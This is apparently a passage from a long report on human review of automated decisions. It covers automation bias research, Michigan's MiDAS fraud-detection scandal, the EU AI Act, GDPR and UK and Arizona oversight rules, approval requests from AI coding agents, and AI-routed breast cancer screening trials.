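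A reviewer can also classify a case correctly and still act on the system's error. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists sometimes put a breast scan in the right category despite a wrong AI risk estimate. In 19.4% of those cases, they changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. An agency that tests its caseworkers should therefore check what they do with a claim as well as how they classify it.

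The harm from wrong AI advice has to be weighed against the benefit of right advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that people reading X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would raise average accuracy if it were right more than about 26% of the time. For students, who gained 13.0 points from right advice and lost 9.6 from wrong advice, the threshold is about 42%. A system above the threshold could still do more harm than good if the errors it adds are more serious than those it prevents.

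### Anchoring

Researchers often measure anchoring with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

The weight a pathologist gives an AI's advice is how far they move from their first estimate toward the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40% and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the pathologists' own earlier estimates did.

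This is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because giving advice half the weight is sensible if it is independent and about as reliable as your own estimate. Anchoring does harm when people give the same weight to bad advice.

To test whether radiologists catch an AI's errors, Filippo Pesapane's team at the European Institute of Oncology in Italy had six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when the wrong advice came after their own reading, radiologists inappropriately changed their minds in 33.9% of cases. When it came first, they followed it in 36.1% of cases.

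### Rare targets and tired reviewers

People miss rare things even without a machine to mislead them. In an early experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of images, but 30% when they appeared in only 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to people demanding more evidence before they report a target when targets are rare. In effect, they raise their own decision threshold, even when a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

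Routing changes how rare the targets are among the cases reviewers see. In Wolfe's example, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), 0.4% of scans in a screening programme show disease. If software removed half of the scans, all of them healthy, the rate among the rest would still be only 0.8%.

The benefits agency's screen has a stronger effect, because 27% of flagged claims are fraudulent, compared with 2% of all claims. But only 20 of the 9,330 cleared claims are fraudulent, so caseworkers who checked those too would probably miss some of the frauds. The effect may also work in reverse at the top of the scale. Only one in 20 claims scored 0.95 is valid, so a caseworker who reviews many of them may stop looking for valid ones and treat an honest claimant as a fraud, which is the more serious mistake for the agency.

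The effect of fatigue is less clear. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report occasional double jumps. They began to miss more of the jumps after about half an hour. Real work doesn't always follow this pattern. In 2016, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reported a trial covering about 1.2 million women in England, in which the second of two mammogram readers worked through some batches in the opposite order from the first. If tiredness caused many misses, this should have led to more cancers being found, because the two readers would have been tired on different scans, but it made no difference to the number found.

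### When reviewers do correct the machine

Some of the best evidence in favour of human review comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen calls about possible child abuse are given a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time the software calculated some of its inputs incorrectly, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

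The staff noticed many of the scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score of 11 to 15 but the correct score was higher, they sent almost 60% of the cases for investigation, compared with about 30% of other cases in that range. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, so the staff were probably right to worry about them.

The staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high. The software marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close one. They investigated 66% of all the marked cases and 57% of those the software had marked by mistake. The difference is discouraging for the benefits agency, because a score that is too high can lead it to stop someone's benefits wrongly.

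De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the staff did as well as they did. The staff could hear the allegation and look up the original records, including information the software had got wrong. They had also learned to do the job before the score existed, and newer staff might rely on it more. The study was not a randomised experiment, so it can't show which reason mattered most. Many of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones.

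*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in another child-protection agency, where teams of social workers could see a risk score for a random selection of 4,681 referrals. The teams decided which families to investigate and consulted the score in at least 73% of these decisions. Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21% among the children in that group, although the teams investigated no more families. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but this is less certain than the fall in injuries because the algorithm never made the decisions in the trial.

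In a similar trial of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, giving supervisors a score reduced later reports of maltreatment, according to *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*.

Doctors also sometimes reject an AI's wrong answers. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the AI 86 times, and they were right 76 of those times. That count includes only cases where most of them disagreed with the AI, so we can't tell from it how often they accepted a wrong answer.

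Studies may disagree partly because their participants differ. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, when experts did tasks from their own jobs than when online workers judged unfamiliar cases for small payments. The mammography experiments found large effects even with experts, but they included far more AI mistakes than a clinic would see. When mistakes are less common, a reviewer has fewer chances to be misled but may also be less alert to each one.

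### Are people and AI better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. They measured differences in standard deviations so they could compare tasks scored in different ways. People with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53. But when researchers also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

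The first comparison favors human review, but the second matters more for an agency deciding whether to add a person to a process. The result depends largely on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the same team's earlier analysis of 106 experiments, in which the combination beat the person alone by 0.46 when the person was stronger and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. This supports having the system defer selected cases to people rather than sending them every case.

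Individual results vary widely around these averages, and only 171 of the 1,955 in the newer analysis can be used for the second comparison. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with small checks by the researchers. Still, the two analyses agree on the main pattern even though they cover almost entirely different studies.

### What imperfect review costs the agency

This is how the error-prone caseworker from the previous section, who wrongly stops 5% of valid claims and misses 20% of frauds, compares with the agency's other options:

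| Policy | Wrongful stops | Missed frauds | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every flagged claim automatically | 490 | 20 | $4,430,000 |
| Review every flagged claim, caseworker who errs | 24.5 | 56 | $410,500 |
| Pay every claim | 0 | 200 | $200,000 |
| Review every flagged claim, faultless caseworker | 0 | 20 | $154,000 |

If she wrongly stops a share *a* of the valid claims and misses a share *b* of the frauds,

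total cost = $154,000 + *a* × $4,410,000 + *b* × $180,000.

Each percentage point of wrongful stops therefore costs $44,100, and each percentage point of missed frauds costs $1,800. If she still misses 20% of the frauds, she must wrongly stop no more than one of the 490 valid claims for reviewing every flag to be cheaper than paying every claim. Few reviewers in these experiments came close to that rate. If automation bias doubled her rate of wrongful stops to 10%, the total would rise to $631,000.

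The agency can avoid most of this problem by reviewing only claims in the narrower band from the previous section. If the scores and the reviewer's error rates are accurate, that policy can't cost more on average than paying everyone. But the agency has to know her error rates, and the conditions of the review can change them.

### Which remedies work

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer is an obvious way to keep their judgement independent, but the evidence for it is mixed. Earlier studies described in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* suggest that computer marks on an image do more harm if they appear at the start than if they appear after the reader's first decision. In Pesapane's experiment, however, wrong advice did almost as much harm when it came after the radiologist's first reading. The percentages for the two orders measure slightly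 different things, because only radiologists who read the image before seeing the advice could abandon a correct first reading.

Pesapane's team still recommends a first reading without the AI, and recording that reading would at least let a hospital see when the AI changed someone's mind. The benefits agency could likewise hide the score until the caseworker has written down a decision. But if the agency sends her only flagged claims, she already knows that the software flagged them. If it also sent her some claims that the software had cleared, she would have less reason to assume that any given claim was suspect, but each added review would cost $200.

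Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help reviewers catch AI errors. Radiologists in Pesapane's study followed wrong advice in 17.8% of cases when they saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI, compared with 36.1% when the advice came first and without heatmaps. But the heatmaps came in the last of three rounds with the same scans, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people gained more from AI when it explained its advice, though the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can make people trust wrong advice more.

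Showing the system's confidence may help people decide when to rely on it, but it doesn't necessarily improve their decisions, as Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 in experiments where online workers predicted people's incomes. The Allegheny example suggests giving caseworkers the original documents as well as the software's account of them, because an explanation built from the wrong inputs may look reasonable.

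**More time per case.** Rosbach and colleagues gave the pathologists only ten seconds each for half of the images. Under this limit, wrong advice didn't overturn correct judgements more often, but the errors it caused were larger, and the pathologists relied more on the AI overall. Removing a tight limit therefore seems worthwhile. Forcing people to slow down is less promising, because *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists a delay before answering among several methods that failed to eliminate the low-prevalence effect.

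If longer reviews cut the caseworker's rate of wrongful stops from 5% to 2.5%, the agency would save $110,250, or about $165 per review, so it could afford to spend almost twice as long on each claim.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. People who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one rejected fewer wrong figures, but also fewer correct ones, so the effect on accuracy was small. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

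How often participants caught a mistake depended most on its type. They caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit, but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules. Similarly, a bonus won't help caseworkers catch violations of benefit rules they don't know.

**Seeded test cases.** An organisation can slip cases with known answers into reviewers' ordinary work. Becker and colleagues tried this with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls, where only one display in ten contained a T. Adding displays known to contain a T, or a short block of displays in which half did, helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any extra false alarms. In a second experiment with two targets, T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the test displays. The test cases seem to work mainly by making a target feel less rare, so they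 have to resemble the real targets.

Airports in many countries project images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, mostly to train and monitor screeners. If the agency similarly mixed test claims into its caseworkers' reviews but used only fraudulent ones, the caseworkers might become more suspicious of everyone. It should also include valid claims that look fraudulent, since wrongly stopping a valid claim costs nine times as much as missing a fraud.

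The agency could require a second caseworker, with the same error rates, to agree before it stops a claim. If the two made mistakes independently, wrongful stops would fall from 24.5 to about 1.2. The pair would miss more frauds, because either caseworker could release a fraudulent claim, but the total cost, including the second reviews, would fall from $410,500 to about $263,500. If the second caseworker repeated half of the first one's wrongful stops, the total would be about $362,800.

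It is hard for two reviewers to judge a case independently when both see the same score. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that pairs in a flight simulation were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated instructions. Becker and colleagues review studies with conflicting results on whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

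A person checking after an AI may also end up with worse results than one checking after a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the final decision was right 80.8% of the time after an AI first reading and 85.0% after a radiologist's. The AI's first readings were right only 74.0% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists'. The second readers corrected more of the AI's mistakes than of their colleagues', but the final results were still worse because the AI had made more mistakes to begin with.

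In Skitka's experiment, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Experience also helps, but the most experienced group in Pesapane's study still followed the altered advice about 30% of the time.

Telling people after every case whether they were right can make them miss rare targets more often because, as Caruso and colleagues explain, nearly all of the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In one mammography experiment they describe, summaries given after each block of cases exaggerated the number of misses, which made people too ready to report cancer. An agency shouldn't deceive its staff like this, but it could give them periodic summaries that show the cost of each kind of error.

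### Approval requests from AI agents

An AI agent that writes software or handles files may ask its user's permission before it runs a command or changes something. Users review many of these requests, usually while doing other work. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of them.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because most requests may be harmless. If one in 1,000 is harmful, someone who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and may go for weeks without any sign of a problem. People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. If users missed 30% of harmful requests, as people did with rare targets in Wolfe's experiment, a company with 100,000 requests a month would let through about 30 of the 100 harmful ones.

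The most promising remedy is to ask users for permission less often. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that running the agent in a sandbox, which restricts the files and websites it can reach, had cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. If all the removed requests were harmless, the harmful share of the rest would rise from one in 1,000 to one in 160, and users would have more time to review each one.

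Experienced users seem to be moving away from approving individual steps. In figures Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which suggests that some of them were watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong.

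## What counts as human review in law and in practice

Human review is meaningful only if the reviewer has a real chance of reaching a different decision from the software's. This requires enough time, the relevant information, the competence to judge it and the authority to overrule the software. A caseworker who signs whatever decision the software suggests reviews claims only in name, because the outcomes would be the same without her. Several laws now depend on this distinction between nominal and meaningful review, which was also central to a scandal over unemployment benefits in Michigan.

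### Michigan's fraud system

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud, rule on it and collect the penalties. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how it worked.

MiDAS compared benefit records with the wages employers reported each quarter. If an employer gave only a quarterly total, MiDAS divided it equally among the 13 weeks. Suppose a man earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost his job and properly claimed benefits for the other seven. MiDAS would record $500 in wages for every week, so he would appear to have been working while he claimed benefits.

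The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they thought they were entitled to benefits. Its rules treated the answer "I needed the money" as fraud, even if the claimant had denied intentionally giving false information. They also treated it as fraud if the claimant didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. Many people never saw the questionnaire, because MiDAS reviewed six years of claims and wrote to old addresses or posted messages in online accounts that people no longer used. The emails telling them to check their accounts didn't mention fraud.

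A person found guilty had to repay the benefits with interest, plus a penalty of four times the benefits if they totaled $500 or more. Patti Jo Cahoo was billed $7,095 for the benefits and $28,380 for the penalty. If a claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, MiDAS could start taking the money from tax refunds and wages. Appealing in time didn't always prevent this. Grant Bauserman promptly protested a bill for $19,910, but the agency still took his tax refund, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). Almost ten months after accusing him, the agency accepted that he had been eligible and returned the money.

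Under Michigan law, an overpayment is fraud only if the claimant intentionally misled the agency, and MiDAS had no way to judge intent. A caseworker could have helped most with that question. But CSG, the contractor managing the project, recommended automation partly because staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud" that they thought too harsh. In hindsight, that reluctance seems to have been one of the agency's better safeguards against wrongful fraud findings.

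### What the re-examination found

The agency later re-examined its fraud findings. The best-known result is an early one. It had reversed 20,965 of the first 22,427 findings it looked at, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). These were cases that the computer had decided alone. The agency then turned to cases with some staff involvement, and by May 2017 it had reversed 6,872 of 14,454, or 47.5%. The final figures, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), are slightly lower for both groups:

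| Fraud findings that nobody had appealed | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Cases with an investigator had half the error rate, but the investigator may not account for the whole difference, because nobody assigned the cases at random and the two groups differed in other ways. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) reports that the staff cases also involved contact with the claimant. People the agency could reach may have been easier to judge correctly, whoever made the decision.

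The re-examination also reversed every finding based on a failure to reply, whether or not the claimant had cheated. The computer-only group probably contained more of these cases, which would widen the gap. In most reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but hadn't meant to commit fraud, so a reversal doesn't mean that the claimant owed nothing.

Even the line between the groups is unclear. Staff could decide a case by following the same decision trees as the software. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee entered his old questionnaire answers and opened the investigation, and an automatic process closed it about four hours later. Another employee swore that she had decided the case herself. The agency once estimated that only about 14.8% of all its fraud findings might have been fully automated, as an earlier lawsuit used the term, but the computer-only group in the table makes up 64%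 of the cases.

The 44% is more informative on its own. Nearly 5,000 of the staff-case findings reversed by May 2017, or 72%, had relied on averaged wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Some of the claimants may have worked while claiming, but an investigator couldn't tell from an average. Involving a person did little good when that person had the same inadequate information as the software.

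Appeals didn't make up for this. Claimants had settled only 4,955 cases by appealing, about 7% of the total, and the agency eventually reversed about 70% of the rest. An organisation that relies on complaints to find its false positives could miss most of them.

In September 2015, a US Department of Labor official told the agency's director that every fraud finding needs a complete investigation, that the claimant must first be able to answer the allegations, and that an automated system may not make the decision. The director replied that her staff had found no such limit in the rules, according to FindLaw's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The agency had stopped making fraud decisions automatically in August.

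Compensation took much longer. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages, and in January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, as Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. In a separate case in 2023, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), a federal appeals court ruled that four claimants couldn't sue two of the agency's supervisors. It reasoned that the claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and that no earlier case had clearly established that this was inadequate. The court left open whether the notices were constitutional.

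### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists many of these, including systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits or to reclaim them, so the invented agency's screen would probably count. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

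The law divides the work between the developer and the organisation that uses the system. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must enable the people overseeing the system to

- understand what it can and can't do, and spot when it is going wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system safely.

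The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act mentions automation bias only among the developer's duties, although the organisation using the system controls much of what causes it, such as workload and training. They also see a considerable risk that developers will treat the duty as a requirement to print a warning. In the experiment described earlier, training about automation bias left omission errors unchanged, so a warning alone probably wouldn't achieve much.

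It will also be hard to prove that an overseer was biased. A single wrong decision rarely shows bias, because careful people make mistakes too. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts, who could look for signs of inattention in the timing of overseers' decisions. The Act should help, because it requires organisations to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define clear standards for when oversight is "effective".

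### GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person is normally entitled to ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. (Where a law authorises the decision, that law has to supply suitable safeguards.)

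An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token reviewer. European data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. But according to the German court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the agency could say it made no decision and the lender couldn't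 explain the score.

SCHUFA's score went to a separate company, so the ruling doesn't directly settle what happens when an agency's caseworkers use the agency's own software. But its reasoning could still apply to an agency whose caseworkers confirm nearly every flag. Only 27% of the invented agency's flags are right, so caseworkers who confirmed 95% of them would struggle to explain why.

### The UK's test

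The UK has had a different rule since 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The ICO, the data protection regulator, published a draft of *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) for consultation on 31 March. It is meant to help organisations apply the test and will inform a later statutory code.

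A decision that fails the test is usually still legal. An organisation can let software decide alone if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records, so an agency that screened disability claims automatically would need explicit consent or a legal basis that meets further conditions.

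The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A process would pass this test even if its reviewer could intervene but never did.

### Arizona's rule for health insurers

Some American states have written rules for one industry at a time. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, applies when health insurers refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary. A medical director must individually review each refusal, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

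Rules like this would catch the signing of refusals in bulk. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. These doctors had the qualifications and authority to disagree, but no time to find a reason to. Cigna replied that the system didn't deny anyone care because it handled payment for treatment patients had already received.

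Arizona's rule covers only refusals, so an insurer can still approve claims automatically. That makes sense if wrongly refusing care does more harm than wrongly paying for it. The benefits agency would take the same approach if it ruled out automatic stops.

### Which reviews would fail

The four tests ask for different things:

| Test | Time | Information | Competence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
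| AI Act | No minimum, but "necessary support" | The system's limits and how to read its output | Necessary competence and training | To override or stop the system |
| GDPR, with the 2018 guidance | No minimum | All relevant data | Enough to change the decision | To change the decision |
| UK Act | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified, but involvement must be "meaningful" |
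| Arizona | No minimum, but one refusal at a time | More than someone else's recommendation | A medical director | To decide independently |

None of these tests sets a minimum review time, though too little time may be the easiest failing to detect. If one caseworker reviewed all 670 of the agency's flagged claims in an eight-hour day, she would spend about 43 seconds on each. That would be hard to defend under any of the tests, and approving the whole list with one click would be even harder to defend.

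If a caseworker sees only the score and the software's summary, her review would probably not meet the GDPR guidance, and an Arizona medical director in that position would have trouble showing independent judgement. Michigan's investigators had a similar problem when they worked from averaged wages. The case is less clear if a caseworker can confirm a flag alone but needs a supervisor's permission to clear one. She has some authority, but the agency has made it easier to agree with the software than to disagree. Where wrongly stopping benefits is the worse mistake, it would make more sense to require permission to stop them.

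If a person reads the file only after the claimant appeals, the original decision is still automated. Arizona's rule would forbid automating a medical refusal in this way. The GDPR and the UK Act can allow such decisions with the right legal basis and safeguards, but Michigan's low rate of appeals is a reason not to rely on appeals for human review.

A review can also satisfy all these laws and still be a bad idea. The invented agency's error-prone caseworker might be trained, unhurried and free to disagree with the software, but having her review every flag would cost more than paying every claim. The legal tests mostly concern the conditions reviewers work under, so an agency has to measure the results separately.

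### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks this kind of law can make matters worse. In a 2022 paper, he examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms. His main criticisms were that people generally can't do what the policies require, such as recognising and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the caseworker who checks it, and if something goes wrong, the blame falls on her instead of on the managers who bought the system.

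Green proposes that institutions should be responsible for oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because the agency could no longer assume that its reviewers will catch mistakes. The Michigan agency would have had to justify treating averaged wages and unanswered letters as evidence of fraud, and checking a few hundred old cases by hand would probably have shown that this was unjustified.

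One could reply that Green's first criticism is too general, because the Allegheny County staff noticed many of the software's mistakes. But their success may have depended on details such as access to the original records, so it supports Green's demand for evidence about each system more than it supports a general rule that a person must be involved.

Another reply is that human review gives people a hearing as well as catching the software's errors. In 15% of the staff-case reversals in Michigan up to May 2017, the agency had contacted the claimant and learned something new. A test of how well caseworkers judge existing files would miss this benefit. Many people would also think they deserved a hearing even if it rarely changed the result.

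Institutional approval can also be nominal. Michigan's forms went through a drafting team, the legal department, a policy director and the head of the agency. The policy director, Stephen Geskey, testified that he had advised against the decision trees for fraud and that nobody had listened. Unlike this internal sign-off, Green's proposal requires evidence and public approval, but a legislature eager to save money might still approve a bad system.

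Laux and Ruschemeier suggest making the existing law more demanding. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, and they argue that this should mean measures that make automation bias less likely. They want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and both developers and users to be accountable. These changes would meet part of Green's first criticism, but not his demand for public approval.

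They also warn that developers might respond by encouraging overseers to reject too many of a system's outputs. The harm from this depends on which outputs people reject. At the benefits agency, a caseworker who clears flags too readily would probably do much less harm than one who confirms them too readily.

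## Tests of case routing in breast cancer screening

Google's researchers tested CoDoC only on past mammograms and chest X-rays. But since 2021, breast screening services in Sweden, Germany, Spain and Scotland have tested other ways of dividing scans between software and radiologists in routine screening. No other field has tested case routing on this scale with such good information about which decisions were correct.

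Breast cancer screening suits tests of case routing because programmes are large enough for trials with 100,000 women. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram, which gives researchers a standard to compare against and a second reading they might be able to drop. The second reading matters, because for 23% of the cancers that screening found in Norway, only one of the two radiologists had flagged the mammogram, according to *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*. Cancer is also rare, at roughly five to seven cases per 1,000 women screened, so radiologists spend most of their time on scans that show no cancer.

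Above all, researchers can usually find out later whether a woman had cancer. A biopsy can settle whether a woman with a suspicious scan has cancer, and cancer registries record many of the cancers that screening missed. Doctors call a cancer that appears between a clear scan and the next appointment an interval cancer. Some interval cancers weren't visible on the earlier scan. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the scans of 46 women with interval cancers. They classed 17% as false negatives, 41% as true negatives and the rest as showing minimal signs.

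### What the errors cost

In screening, recalling a woman means calling her back for more tests. A false positive is a recall of a woman who doesn't have cancer. It can cause anxiety about breast cancer for up to three years and makes her less likely to attend later screening, according to *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*.

Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, quote Canadian estimates of what the service pays. Screening 1,000 women every two years from age 40 to 74 would lead to 1,484 recalls and 191 biopsies, about 126 of which would find no cancer. The follow-up tests cost about C$86 per recall, roughly the same as a screening mammogram. Treatment costs about C$14,500 for the earliest stage of breast cancer and more than C$500,000 for some cases of the most advanced stage. A missed cancer can therefore cost the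 service far more than an unnecessary recall, in addition to the harm to the woman.

Screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused any trouble, and women are then treated for them unnecessarily. A table of false positives and false negatives leaves out the cost of this overdiagnosis, because these cancers count as true positives.

### MASAI: one reader or two

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, explain the routing. Software called Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10:

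| Risk score | Radiologists | What they could see |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | The score |
| 8–9 | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |

The radiologists had instructions to switch on the software's marks only after reading the scan, and to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The software couldn't recall or clear anyone by itself. About 7% of scans scored 10, so the great majority had one reader instead of two.

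The final results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Together with the earlier figures, they give this comparison:

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
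| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false positives.

The trial established that AI-supported screening was non-inferior on interval cancers, meaning that it wasn't worse than the old method by more than a margin fixed in advance, but it didn't establish a reduction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a 12% reduction as a finding of the trial, based on 82 cases against 93. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The non-inferiority margin was 20%, so the result passed narrowly.

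The higher sensitivity is statistically firmer but hard to interpret. Gommers and colleagues' figures imply 420 cancers in the AI group, counting both screening and interval cancers, and 355 in the other. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of women with cancer. Chance may explain some of the 65 extra diagnoses. Most of the others are probably cancers that standard screening would have found at a later round, and some may be overdiagnosis. Earlier detection and overdiagnosis would both raise the measured sensitivity. Reassuringly, the AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers, an early form that is among the most likely to be harmless. Later screening rounds should help distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis, because earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find in the AI group.

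The trial also tested routing together with risk scores and marks, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the routing and how much from the scores and marks. Radiologists saw the risk scores, which Hernström and colleagues hoped would make them less likely to overlook cancer in high-risk scans or raise false alarms in low-risk ones. But the radiologists didn't simply follow the software, and recalled only 39% of the women in the top 1% of risk.

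### PRAIM: a tag for normal scans and an alert for suspicious ones

The German PRAIM study was much larger, with 461,818 women, but radiologists chose whether to use the AI system for each scan, so the women were not randomly assigned. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues counted a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used the system.

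The software tagged 56.7% of all scans as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert only after a radiologist had judged the scan unsuspicious. It left the rest untagged. Two radiologists still read every scan.

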